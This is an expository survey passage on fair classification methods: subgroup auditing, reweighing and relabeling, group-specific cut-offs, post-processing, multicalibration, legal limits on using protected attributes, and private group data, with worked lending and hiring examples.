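Kearns and colleagues tested fictitious play on Communities and Crime, a data set of 1,994 US communities with 122 features. The task is to predict whether a community is among the 30% with the most violent crime, so always answering "no" is wrong 30% of the time. A false positive is a lower-crime community that the classifier labels high-crime. The researchers treated 18 numerical attributes as protected, mostly about race, such as the share of residents in each racial group and the racial makeup of the police. The groups were defined by linear thresholds on these attributes.

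The experiments used linear regression on the costs in place of both oracles. Most runs swung widely at first but had settled by about 8,000 rounds. The resulting classifiers ranged from 12% error with a weighted gap of 0.025 to 21% error with no unfairness that the auditor could find.

The intermediate options look better than either extreme. In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues cut the weighted gap on these data from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the error rose from 12% to 16%. For a group whose lower-crime communities make up 10% of the data, the gap in false positive rates falls from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

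In the follow-up, Kearns and colleagues also tested whether gerrymandering happens when nobody intends it. If equalizing false positive rates on each attribute separately also made the combinations fair, a more complicated algorithm would be unnecessary. They ran a version of the 2018 reduction on single attributes, splitting numerical ones at their average, and checked the results with the subgroup auditor.

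| Data set | Examples | Protected attributes | Effect of single-attribute constraints on subgroup unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Reduced it, but much less than subgroup constraints did |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Reduced it almost as much as subgroup constraints did |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | Reduced it, but much less than subgroup constraints did |
| Student | 396 | 5 | No consistent effect |

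On the Student data, the subgroup algorithm reduced the measured gap to zero and added 2 points of error. The single-attribute version got the gap no lower than 0.002 and added more than 3 points. The number of protected attributes doesn't explain why results differ between datasets, because Law School and Adult have similar numbers of attributes and gave opposite results. A lender would have to run the subgroup auditor on its own data to find out whether simpler constraints are enough.

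The algorithm didn't always converge. On the Adult dataset, the error was still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds, and loosening γ didn't reliably lower it. Kearns and colleagues still found useful classifiers by keeping those with the best combinations of error and unfairness across all rounds and values of γ. In a few cases, the single-attribute version slightly beat the subgroup algorithm on subgroup fairness at the same error, which couldn't happen with exact oracles.

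An auditor based on regression might also miss the worst group. To test this, Kearns and colleagues ran the algorithm on Communities and Crime with only two protected attributes, the shares of white and black residents, and checked 400 groups by brute force. At the start, 61% of the groups had a weighted gap above 0.02. Communities with many white and few black residents had too many false positives. The bias had reversed by round 7 and again by round 13. By round 1,301, no group's gap exceeded 0.0028. This is good evidence that the auditor works with two attributes, but a similar check with 18 would involve far too many groups.

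All these results describe the training data. The theory bounds the difference between a weighted gap in the sample and the same gap in the population by roughly √((v_H + v_G) ln n / n). Here v_H and v_G are the VC dimensions of the family of classifiers and the family of groups, which measure how flexible each family is. For linear thresholds, the VC dimension is the number of features plus one. With 122 features, 18 protected attributes and 1,994 communities, the bound is about 0.7, ignoring constant factors, while the measured gaps were all below 0.03. Bounds of this kind usually overestimate the difference, but the experiments don't show whether the improvement would hold for new communities.

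### Many groups in reinforcement learning

*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes a series of actions and collects rewards. Each state the agent can visit may belong to several groups. For example, an agent that distributes disaster relief might visit neighborhoods with different demographics. A reward earned in a state counts towards every group the state belongs to. The agent must maximize the total reward while ensuring that each group receives at least a minimum expected reward.

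In their main algorithms the auditor is again the gradual player, as in the 2018 reduction, but it doesn't need a multiplier for every group. It runs Follow the Perturbed Leader over the groups, using past rewards and random noise to ask an oracle which group has received the least. Eaton and colleagues prove that this converges in a polynomial number of rounds in two settings:

- **Few enough states to list.** The bound grows with only the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the sixth power of the number of states.
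- **Too many states to list, but groups that are easy to tell apart.** There must be a small set of states in which any two groups differ somewhere. Conjunctions of d yes-or-no attributes meet this condition with a set of d states.

For other kinds of groups, they use fictitious play, which again converges only in the limit. All three results assume an oracle that can search the groups, so auditing remains hard.

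The floors hold on average over a mixture of policies, so a single policy could still fall below the floor for some group. Eaton and colleagues describe a variant that penalizes each policy's shortfalls separately, so one policy's surplus can't offset another's shortfall. Their experiment used fictitious play on a small network whose nodes formed three groups. Without constraints, the best policy was to move to a node in the group with the highest reward and stay there. With a floor of 0.04 per step, all three groups reached the minimum within a few rounds, but three groups are too few to test how well the method works with exponentially many.

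## How pre-processing and post-processing relate to the reduction

In each round of the reduction, the learner gets the training data with new weights and sometimes new labels. Two older pre-processing methods, reweighing and relabeling, also change weights and labels, but only once, before training. Kamiran and Calders (2011) describe both in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. They measure discrimination as the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions, so their target is demographic parity.

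### Reweighing and relabeling

Reweighing gives each example a weight that depends only on its group and its label. The weight is the share of the data that this combination would have if group and label were independent, divided by the share it really has:

W(a, y) = P[A = a] × P[Y = y] / P[A = a, Y = y]

In the example of the lender with three classifiers, group a has 40% of the applicants, and 35% of all applicants would repay. If group and repayment were independent, 14% of all applicants would be in group a and have the label "repaid". The true share is 9.6%, so reweighing gives each of these applicants a weight of 14/9.6 = 1.46. The table compares reweighing's weights with those the game reaches under demographic parity.

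| | a, repaid | a, defaulted | b, repaid | b, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 1.46 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| The game at equilibrium | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

After reweighing, people who repaid make up 35% of each group's total weight, so the weighted data show no link between group and repayment. For learning algorithms that don't accept weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the data in the same proportions.

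Relabeling, which they call "massaging", changes labels instead:

1. Train an ordinary model that scores each person's chance of a positive label.
2. Compute M, the gap between the groups' shares of positive labels times n_a × n_b / n, where n_a and n_b are the sizes of the groups and n is their sum.
3. In the group with the lower share, take the M people with negative labels who have the highest scores, and make their labels positive.
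4. In the other group, take the M people with positive labels who have the lowest scores, and make their labels negative.
5. Train the final classifier on the changed data.

With 1,000 past applicants, the lender's M is 0.183 × 400 × 600 / 1,000, or about 44. After the swap, 140 of the 400 people in group a and 210 of the 600 in group b count as having repaid, which is 35% of each. Kamiran and Calders show that fewer changes could not equalize the groups while keeping the overall share of positive labels the same. They pick borderline people because changing those labels should reduce accuracy the least. Reweighing shifts the weight of 44 people in each group, the same amount as the swap, but spreads the change over everyone with the same group and label.

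### Nobody checks the result

Reweighing's weights resemble the game's, but they fit a different constraint. Under demographic parity, the auditor changes the cost of approving someone by the same amount for everyone in a group, which is −0.25 in group a at equilibrium. Reweighing is equivalent to changing that cost by −0.46 for people in group a who repaid and by −0.14 for those who defaulted. Changes that vary with the label arise under equalized odds. Agarwal and colleagues note in a footnote that their grid search can reach reweighing's weights under equalized odds but not under demographic parity, the constraint reweighing was designed for.

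In the game, reweighing is a single move by an equalized odds auditor, who puts a penalty of 0.044 on both the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. The penalty is the product of the two groups' shares and the difference in their repayment rates (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.183), so it does not depend on the classifier.

The small differences in the table affect which classifier the lender gets. With the game's weights, h1 and h2 tie. Under reweighing, h1 has the lower weighted error for nearly any split of its mistakes between the groups that is consistent with the lender's figures. The lender would then get h1, with its full 18-point disparity, as it would have without reweighing.

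The bank with 320 customers is a starker example. The weights are 0.8 for Blue customers who repaid and Green customers who defaulted, and 1.33 for everyone else, which makes each group's weighted repayment rate 50%. But by weight, 70% of customers with strong records repaid and 30% of those with weak records did, so the learner still approves customers with strong records and refuses those with weak ones, and the disparity is still 25 points. Relabeling 20 customers in each group doesn't change the rule either.

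Kamiran and Calders claim only that a classifier trained on balanced data is "likely" to discriminate less. Neither method includes a step that measures the trained classifier and tries again. The reduction would measure the 25-point gap and keep increasing the penalty on it until the rule changed, although parity would raise this bank's error to 50%. The bank might well prefer to keep the gap, but it would know how much error parity would add.

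Another kind of pre-processing replaces the features themselves. Zemel and colleagues proposed learned fair representations in 2013. As Hardt and colleagues describe it, an algorithm recodes each person's features so that the new code is independent of the protected attribute but keeps as much other information as possible. If the independence is exact, the codes have the same distribution in every group, so every classifier that uses only the code satisfies demographic parity, including classifiers trained later. This guarantee is stronger than the one reweighing provides. But recoding is also less targeted, because it removes information before anyone knows which decisions will require it, and exact independence doesn't by itself ensure equalized odds.

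### A separate cut-off for each group

Kamiran and Calders also considered giving each group its own cut-off score. They treated this as a benchmark for other methods to approach but didn't recommend it, because it uses group membership in the decision itself, which a company may have to defend in court. Hardt and colleagues proposed it as a method five years later.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity each require only one rate to match across groups, so one cut-off per group is enough. Equalized odds is harder because each group's cut-off has to make two rates match at once.

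Each cut-off gives a group a false positive rate and a true positive rate, which we can plot as a point. As the cut-off falls from the highest score to the lowest, the point traces the group's ROC curve, from the corner where the lender approves nobody to the corner where it approves everyone. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, but their curves may meet only at these two corners, which are of little use.

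The lender can also choose at random between two cut-offs, which lets it reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. For each group, it can therefore reach the whole region between the diagonal and the curve, with any dents in the curve filled in. The best point it can reach for both groups lies on the upper-left edge of the area where their regions overlap. That edge follows whichever group's curve is lower, so the lender has to predict less well than it could for the other group. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the lender can gain only by learning to predict better for the group it predicts worst.

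At the bank, the best point both groups can reach has a false positive rate of 35.7% and a true positive rate of 64.3%.

| | Approves strong records | Approves weak records | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 71.4% of the time | Never | 64.3% | 35.7% |
| Green | Always | 28.6% of the time | 64.3% | 35.7% |

The error rises from 25% to 35.7%. Without using the group, the bank could equalize these rates only at an error of 50%.

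This method gives exact equalized odds, but most users would accept approximate equality. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives a linear program for this. The program chooses a point in each group's region to minimize total error, while keeping the groups' true positive rates within a tolerance r of each other, and likewise their false positive rates. With r at 10 percentage points, the bank's error is 33%. A tolerance can also reduce or remove the need for randomness, because each group's point can move back towards the edge of its region, where a fixed cut-off may be enough. The bank would need a tolerance of 40 percentage points to avoid randomness entirely, but only because its scores take just two values.

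### The same Lagrangian, solved after training

Group cut-offs are also what the reduction produces when nothing limits the learner. Suppose the learner may use any function of the features X and the group A, and let p be the true probability that an applicant repays, given both. Refusing the applicant has an expected cost of p, the chance that the refusal is a mistake. Approving has an expected cost of 1 − p plus the auditor's adjustment for the applicant's group, which we can call δ. Approving is cheaper when

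1 − p + δ < p, or p > (1 + δ)/2.

So the learner's best reply is a cut-off on p. Without a penalty it is one half. At the lender's equilibrium prices, δ is −0.25 in group a and 0.167 in group b, so the cut-offs are 0.375 and 0.583. The lender would approve someone in group a with a 40% chance of repaying and refuse someone in group b with a 55% chance. (With every function available, the game would probably settle on a different price, since 1/6 was the equilibrium for three particular classifiers. The reply would still be a cut-off for each group.)

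Equalized odds has separate adjustments for people who would repay, δ₁, and people who would default, δ₀. The same comparison gives

p > (1 + δ₀)/(2 + δ₀ − δ₁),

as long as the denominator is positive. The prices that support the bank's solution put the cut-off at 75% for Blue and 25% for Green. Those are the repayment rates of Blue customers with strong records and Green customers with weak ones, the very people whose loans the solution leaves to chance. At those prices approving and refusing them cost the same, so the bank is free to split them in whatever proportion equalizes the rates.

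Post-processing therefore solves the same Lagrangian as the reduction, but after training. It estimates p once and then finds only a few multipliers, whereas the reduction fits a new classifier every time the multipliers change.

Pre-processing can also produce similar cut-offs by weighting the training data. An unlimited learner trained for ordinary accuracy on data weighted 1.25 to 0.75 in group a arrives at a cut-off of 0.375. With reweighing's own weights, it arrives at 0.370 in group a and 0.577 in group b. These are very close to the game's cut-offs in this example, but reweighing would give the same two numbers whatever features the lender had. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) develops a pre-processing method based on resampling, an in-processing method based on group-specific costs, and a post-processing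 method based on group cut-offs, all designed to recover the same optimal fair classifier. The stage at which a lender acts seems to matter less than whether anyone sets the weights or cut-offs according to the resulting disparity.

### How good the score has to be

The true probabilities are unknown in practice, so it matters what happens when estimates are used instead. Hardt and colleagues first prove that a rule based only on an applicant's group and true probability of repaying, p, can do as well as the best fair classifier of any kind. Given any fair classifier, each applicant's decision can be replaced with the classifier's decision about a random person from the same group with the same p. The new decisions depend only on p and the group, and the error rate and every group's rates stay the same on average because people with the same group and p repay equally often.

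They then bound the extra loss from using an estimated score. For each combination of group and label, they compare the share of people above each cut-off under the estimate with the share under the true probabilities. If the largest difference is d, the best equalized odds classifier derived from the estimate has a loss at most 2√2 × d above the optimum. With d = 0.01, that is 2.8 percentage points. A small d is a fairly mild condition, because it requires the score distributions to be close but doesn't require each person's score to be right.

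A bad score mainly reduces accuracy. Hardt and colleagues set the cut-offs using data on scores, groups and true outcomes, so the resulting rates match across groups on those data even if the scores are nearly worthless.

But post-processing can reduce accuracy to chance. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. Half of all people have a positive label. With the example's adjustable error rate set to 5%, group membership matches the label 95% of the time, and a single feature X matches it 90% of the time. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier ignores X and predicts from the group alone. Post-processing then has only the group to work with, so it can treat the two groups alike only by ignoring group membership. That leaves a constant prediction or a coin toss, with an error of 50%. Predicting from X would have satisfied equalized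 odds with an error of 10%.

The reduction avoids this problem. The group-based classifier approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so its true positive rates differ by 100 percentage points. With any penalty weight above 0.05 on that gap, X has the lower penalized error.

Keeping the probabilities would also have avoided the failure. Someone in the favored group has a 99% chance of a positive label if X is positive and a 68% chance if it isn't. In the other group, the chances are 32% and 1%. A cut-off between 68% and 99% for the favored group and between 1% and 32% for the other reproduces X exactly. The failure came from rounding the score to yes or no before correcting it, and no theorem about good scores covers that step.

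Woodworth and colleagues give a second example, and rounding doesn't explain its result. They train a score with squared error, the usual loss for estimating probabilities, but allow the model to use only one feature. Training selects group membership as that feature, and post-processing again returns a constant. Such restrictions are hard to avoid with limited data. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be part of training.

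However, they prove that training under a constraint alone makes poor use of the data, so they recommend that the lender train a classifier under an approximate constraint on half of the data, then post-process it on the other half. This works because of one of their lemmas, which Mozannar and colleagues also use: the best post-processed classifier has an error no higher than the original's error plus the original's disparity. If training reduces the gap in true and false positive rates to 3 points at an error of 13%, post-processing can remove the gap entirely and keep the error at 16% or less. For the group-based classifier above, the same bound is 105%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

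Cruz and Hardt saw no sign of the trap in the census and health-survey tables they tested, perhaps because boosted trees estimate probabilities well on such data.

A restricted family can also put the reduction at a disadvantage, because the reduction looks for the best fair mixture inside the family, while post-processing can produce classifiers outside it. If the bank's family contains only rules based on payment records, the lowest error the reduction can achieve under equalized odds is 50%, but post-processing with group cut-offs achieves 35.7%.

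### Cut-offs without the group, and with a guarantee

The method of Hardt and colleagues requires each applicant's group at decision time, but later methods use an estimate of the group instead. If an applicant's features imply a 70% chance of being in group a, the expected adjustment at the lender's equilibrium is 0.7 × (−0.25) + 0.3 × 0.167 = −0.125, so the cut-off is 0.4375.

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, build such a rule on top of any trained model. With two groups, choosing the rule requires searching over only one number. They prove that with a chosen probability, such as 95%, the disparity on new people stays within the user's limit. The proof holds for any sample size and any distribution of the data, whereas earlier post-processing methods generally met the limit only as the sample grew. This guarantee reduces accuracy, especially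 when the rule has to infer a person's group. If the limit is very strict, a rule without access to the group may have little predictive value.

### One score for many constraints

A bank that wants to compare five definitions of fairness at ten tolerances each has to run the reduction 50 times, because a run for one constraint doesn't solve another. In *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022) ask what properties a single score would need to work for all of these constraints.

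Their answer is multicalibration. A score is calibrated if 60% of people with a score of 0.6 have a positive label, and likewise for every other score. It is multicalibrated if this also holds, at least approximately, within each of a large collection of subgroups. The guarantee requires this collection to include the protected groups, the people each classifier in some comparison family would approve, the overlaps between these two kinds of group, and the people selected by the group-dependent cut-offs. Multicalibration is a much weaker requirement than knowing everyone's true probability, and an algorithm with the usual oracle can learn such a score from a realistic amount of data.

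The post-processing step is the game from 2018 with the learner's training removed. The auditor raises and lowers its multipliers by gradient steps, and the learner replies with the cut-off formula. For limits on false positive rates, that reply is to approve when

score > (1 + s)/(2 + s), where s = Σ λ_g (g(x) − β_g).

Here g(x) is 1 if the person belongs to group g and 0 otherwise, β_g is the share of all defaulters who belong to g, and λ_g is the net multiplier on that group's constraint. If 2 + s is negative, the rule approves people with low scores instead. Groups may overlap, and the adjustments for a person in several groups add up. With 20 overlapping groups, this formula needs 20 multipliers, while setting a separate cut-off for each combination of groups could take about a million cut-offs.

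The worst-case number of rounds is even larger than for the reduction. For two groups, a guarantee comparable to the reduction's with a budget of 100 and ν = 0.01 could take about 250 billion rounds, compared with 2.6 billion for the reduction. But each round requires only arithmetic on stored scores, with no model to fit. In a test on Pennsylvania census data, 2,000 rounds were enough to bring the largest weighted gap just under its limit of 0.01.

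If the score's calibration error is at most α, the final classifier's error is at most 5α + 4√α above that of the best fair classifier in the comparison family. This bound is informative only when α is very small. An α of 0.01 allows 45 extra percentage points of error, and reducing that to about 4 requires an α of 0.0001. The method still worked in the Pennsylvania test with a score from ordinary boosted trees, which had no guarantee of multicalibration.

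Unlike in the method of Hardt and colleagues, fairness here also depends on the score. The algorithm sets the cut-offs using false positive rates estimated from the scores rather than from true outcomes, so if the scores are too high for one group, that group's estimated rate will be wrong and so will the cut-offs. But the bank can later tighten, loosen or replace a constraint without new labels, whereas a classifier trained under one constraint may have lost the information that another would need.

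### More than two outcomes

With two possible predictions, an optimal fair classifier is a cut-off. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) works out what replaces the cut-off when there are more. For demographic parity, each class i gets the score

β_i(x) = η_i(x) + Σ λ_(i,a) (1 − p_a(x)/ω_a),

and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score, choosing at random if there is a tie. Here η_i(x) is the probability of class i given the features, p_a(x) is the probability that the person belongs to group a, and ω_a is the group's share of the population. The sum runs over the groups.

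Suppose the lender predicts whether each applicant will pay on time, pay late or default, and one applicant's probabilities are 40%, 45% and 15%. Without a constraint, the prediction is "late". Now suppose the multiplier on group a's rate of "on time" predictions is −0.1, all other multipliers are zero, and group a makes up 40% of the population. If the applicant is certainly in group a, the score for "on time" rises by 0.1 × (1/0.4 − 1) = 0.15 to 0.55, and the prediction changes to "on time". If the features indicate a 50% chance that the applicant is in group a, the score rises by only 0.1 × (0.5/0.4 − 1) = 0.025 to 0.425, and the prediction stays "late".

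The paper derives two algorithms from this formula. The first, a reduction, trains the model repeatedly under changing costs, using a smooth loss instead of counting mistakes. The second trains models for the class and group probabilities once, then solves for the multipliers. Both approach the best possible trade-off between error and disparity as the data grow and the optimization and probability estimates improve. Running the reduction partway and then post-processing the result mostly gave a trade-off that fell between those of the two methods used alone.

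## Access to the protected attribute in training and in use

The reductions approach requires the protected attribute only during training, whereas group-specific cut-offs require each applicant's group when the decision is made. A lender can therefore apply the trained classifier to applicants without knowing their race or sex.

A lender can also include A among the features in X, and then the classifier uses it in decisions. Agarwal and colleagues did this in their own experiments to make the comparison with post-processing fair. Their results therefore don't show how well the reduction works when decisions can't use A.

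### What the law restricts

US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, including decisions based openly on a protected characteristic and the deliberate use of a proxy for one. Disparate impact is the unjustified harm that a neutral-looking rule does to a protected group. Separate cut-offs for men and women risk being disparate treatment, even if they are meant to reduce disparate impact.

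In lending, the restrictions also affect training data. Mozannar and colleagues wrote in 2020 that credit card companies could not ask applicants about their race but had to prove that their decisions didn't discriminate.

Federal agencies retreated from disparate impact in 2026. In August, the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, in line with other agencies (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The same month, seven agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special credit programs for underserved communities (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also cut back three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Two organizations sued over this on October 29, according to a press release from a group that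 represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). These changes reduce the pressure on lenders to lower disparity, but none makes it safer to use race or sex openly in a decision.

The reduction's auditor needs access to the protected attribute, which the law may restrict. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, including for training, unless there is a specific justification, such as explicit consent. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. Developers of these systems may use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be enough, and must delete it afterwards.

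### Hiring by hair length

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue that hiding A from the classifier can make its decisions worse. They simulated an employer that had always hired on experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair. They trained a classifier to equalize hiring rates, using A in training but not in decisions. It came close to parity by favoring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost out on jobs because their hair was short, and several long-haired men gained them.

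To see the drawback in a simpler case, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. At every level of experience, 80% of the women and 20% of the men have long hair.

| Experience | Share who would do well | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| 10 years | 60% | 20 | 10 |
| 8 years | 40% | 20 | 40 |
| 5 years | 20% | 20 | 40 |

The most accurate rule hires everyone with at least ten years. The next table compares it with the best rules under demographic parity, which depend on what information the employer may use.

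| The rule uses | Men hired | Women hired | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience, with no constraint | 60 | 20 | 29% |
| Experience and sex | 60 | 60 | 33% |
| Experience and hair | 48 | 50 | 34.4% |
| Experience only | 47 | 47 | 43% |

An employer that may use sex can lower the women's cut-off to eight years, and nobody loses a job. An employer that may use only experience and hair hires everyone with 12 years, but only the long-haired among those with 8 or 10. Two short-haired women with ten years of experience lose their jobs, while 36 long-haired people with eight years gain one. (This rule slightly overshoots parity. Exact parity would take some randomness and give an error of 34.1%.)

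Lipton and colleagues prove that a rule that doesn't use A can never be more accurate than group cut-offs that hire as many people from each group as that rule does. When those numbers are fixed, the most accurate choice is to hire the people in each group who are most likely to do well. Any other rule replaces some of them with people less likely to do well. The proof assumes that the employer knows the true probabilities, which nobody does in practice.

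They also tested real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers added bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. The fairness constraint changed 43 decisions from admit to reject, and 5 of those applicants were women. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%. Separate cut-offs for men and women did slightly better at the same accuracy, reaching 78.3%. The constrained method could not raise the ratio further, but separate cut-offs could raise it to about 100% while losing less than a percentage point of accuracy. The constrained method used a convex approximation of the parity constraint, so this limit may not apply to the reduction.

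*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds a concern about incentives. In the admissions case, the constraint favors applicants to subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. This puts women who want to study machine learning at a disadvantage, which could reinforce the imbalance.

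### How far the objection goes

One reply is that a rule without A holds everyone to the same written criteria. Lipton and colleagues accept that this fits *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court case about a firefighters' promotion exam, if training under a constraint is like designing a fair test in advance. But if the features fully determine A, a classifier can infer each person's group and reproduce any group cut-offs. They argue that such a classifier should be as legally suspect as one that uses A directly. The legal defense is therefore weakest where the features best predict A, which is also where a rule without A loses the least accuracy.

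A lender that doesn't know an applicant's group can't apply a different cut-off for each group, so it can either use a rule based on the features X or keep the disparity it already has.

The employer could also drop hair length from the data. But then experience becomes the only clue to sex, and exact parity requires the bizarre rule of hiring everyone with eight years of experience, nobody with ten and two-thirds of those with twelve. An employer that removes irrelevant features will often have to tolerate some disparity as well. Lipton and colleagues point out that employers may also be tempted to do the opposite and add features that predict group membership but not performance. In the example, adding hair length cuts the error under parity from 43% to about 34%.

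### The best rule without A

With A available, the best rule under demographic parity approves people whose probability of a positive label, p, exceeds (1 + δ_a)/2, where δ_a is the auditor's adjustment for group a. Without A, the learner has to treat everyone with the same features x alike. The expected cost of approving then includes the average adjustment, weighted by the probability that the person belongs to each group, instead of δ_a. Approving is cheaper when

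p(x) > (1 + Σ P[A = a | X = x] δ_a)/2.

In the hiring example, suppose the adjustment is −0.3 for women and 0.3 for men. Of the 36 long-haired applicants with eight years of experience, 32 are women, so their average adjustment is −0.233 and their cut-off is 38.3%. Their chance of doing well is 40%, so the employer hires them. Of the 18 short-haired applicants with ten years of experience, 16 are men, so their cut-off is 61.7%. Their chance is 60%, so the employer rejects them. The two women in this group get the same higher cut-off because the rule uses the average adjustment for applicants with their hair length and experience, most of whom are men.

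For equalized odds, the adjustments also depend on the label, so the weights are the probabilities of each combination of group and label. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) prove a general version for several protected attributes at once. It covers demographic parity, equalized odds and equal accuracy, with limits on either the difference or the ratio between a group's rate and the overall rate.

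The reduction can find this rule without a separate model of group membership. In the training data, people with similar features but from different groups have different costs, and a sufficiently flexible learner averages those costs when it fits them.

Post-processing without A can use the same formula with estimated group probabilities, as the methods of Hou and Zhang and of Yang and colleagues do. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) takes a similar approach to problems with two or more classes. It guarantees fairness if the group predictor is multicalibrated, even when the label predictor is poor. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) notes that adding a group predictor to its own method would require more data and make fairness depend on how accurately that predictor identifies groups.

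### What it costs to do without A

A rule needs larger adjustments if it uses proxies for people's groups instead of the groups themselves. In the hiring example, reaching parity requires an adjustment of 0.2 in each direction if the employer knows each applicant's sex, and about 0.26 if it knows only their hair length and experience. In the second case, some of the jobs meant for women go to long-haired men, so each additional hire closes less of the gap.

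Hou and Zhang prove that, under equal opportunity, the multiplier stays below a fixed bound when the classifier can use A, however strict the limit on disparity. Without A, there are populations in which the multiplier grows in inverse proportion to the limit. The multiplier also magnifies estimation errors, including errors in predicting group membership. So without A, the best possible rule is both less accurate and harder to learn from limited data.

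The simulation shows both drawbacks. It trained the models on 1,000 people, used another 1,000 to set the adjustment, and limited the gap between two groups' true positive rates.

| Limit on the gap | Error with A | Best possible with A | Error without A | Best possible without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 17.0% | 15.5% | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| 14 points | 17.5% | 15.7% | 28.6% | 23.5% |
| 8 points | 18.3% | 16.1% | 31.2% | 26.3% |

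At the strictest limit, doing without A adds 12.9 points of error. About 10 of these arise because the best possible rule is less accurate without A, and the rest because that rule is hard to learn.

On the Adult income data, with sex as the protected attribute A, the error was about 15% whether or not the classifier used A, even with a fairness limit of 4 points. Tightening the limit hardly affected accuracy in either case, so using A could recover little accuracy. A lender can measure how much leaving out A raises the error by training both kinds of classifier on its own past data, provided those data include A.

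### Training on private group data

People may be willing to reveal their race or sex only if nobody can later recover it. Differential privacy offers a guarantee of this kind by adding random noise. The parameter ε limits how much one person's data can affect the output, and a smaller ε means more privacy.

Jagielski and colleagues applied differential privacy to the reduction in 2018, assuming that the developer knows everyone's true group and must keep the finished model from revealing it. According to Mozannar and colleagues, the bounds Jagielski's group gives on extra error and extra disparity both grow in proportion to 1/ε. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (2019) gives another private version, for a wider range of objectives.

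Mozannar and colleagues study the case where even the developer never learns anyone's group for certain, because each person randomizes their reported group before sending it. With two groups and ε = 1, people report their true group 73% of the time and the other group 27%.

A classifier that doesn't use the reported group is exactly fair to the reported groups if and only if it is exactly fair to the true ones. But if it is unfair, the gap between the reported groups is smaller than the gap between the true groups, because each reported group contains members of both true groups. In the hiring example, the original rule's 40-point gap would appear as 18 points, so an auditor with a tolerance of 20 points would find no violation.

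The auditor can correct the measured gap because it knows how often people misreport their group. With groups of equal size and ε = 1, the true gap is 2.2 times the measured one. The correction multiplies sampling error by the same factor, so the auditor needs almost five times as much data for the same precision. With ε = 0.1, the factor is 20 and the auditor needs 400 times as much data.

Mozannar and colleagues run the reduction on half of the data, using the reported groups, and then post-process the result on the other half with corrected rates. On the Adult data, this gave less disparity than the reduction alone at every level of privacy, but lower accuracy. At strong privacy levels, the reduction alone lost little accuracy because the noise had almost nullified its constraint. The post-processing step uses each applicant's reported group at decision time, so it doesn't help a lender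 that isn't allowed to ask for the group.

### When only some people give their group

A lender may know the protected attribute of only some past applicants. In the method of Mozannar and colleagues, the learner trains on everyone, while the auditor measures disparity only among people whose attribute is known. The accuracy guarantee then depends on the full sample, and the fairness guarantee depends on the smaller sample with known attributes.

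For equalized odds, this works only if whether people report their group is unrelated to the classifier's decision among people with the same group and repayment outcome. The chance of reporting may still depend on group and on repayment. Demographic parity is more demanding, because reporting must be unrelated to the decision within each group as a whole. If people who repaid are more willing to state their race, the measured approval rates will generally be too high, possibly by more in one group than in another.

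Lenders with no group data can use proxies, and a common US method estimates race from surname and address. Such estimates can bias the measured disparity. For equalized odds, group probabilities based on the features X alone generally give the wrong answer, however much data the lender has. Mozannar and colleagues show that probabilities based on both X and the label Y avoid this error, but learning them requires data on some people whose group is known. Agarwal and colleagues left training without any access to the protected attribute A as an open problem.

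## Experiments comparing the methods

The theorems behind the reduction compare its result with the best fair mixture of classifiers from the chosen family. They don't show whether reweighing the data or setting a separate cut-off for each group would work as well with less effort. Agarwal and colleagues compared the methods experimentally in 2018, and later studies repeated the comparison with more data and stricter rules.

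### The 2018 experiments

| Data set | Examples | What the classifier predicts | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, or sex and race together |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Having a prestigious occupation | Sex |

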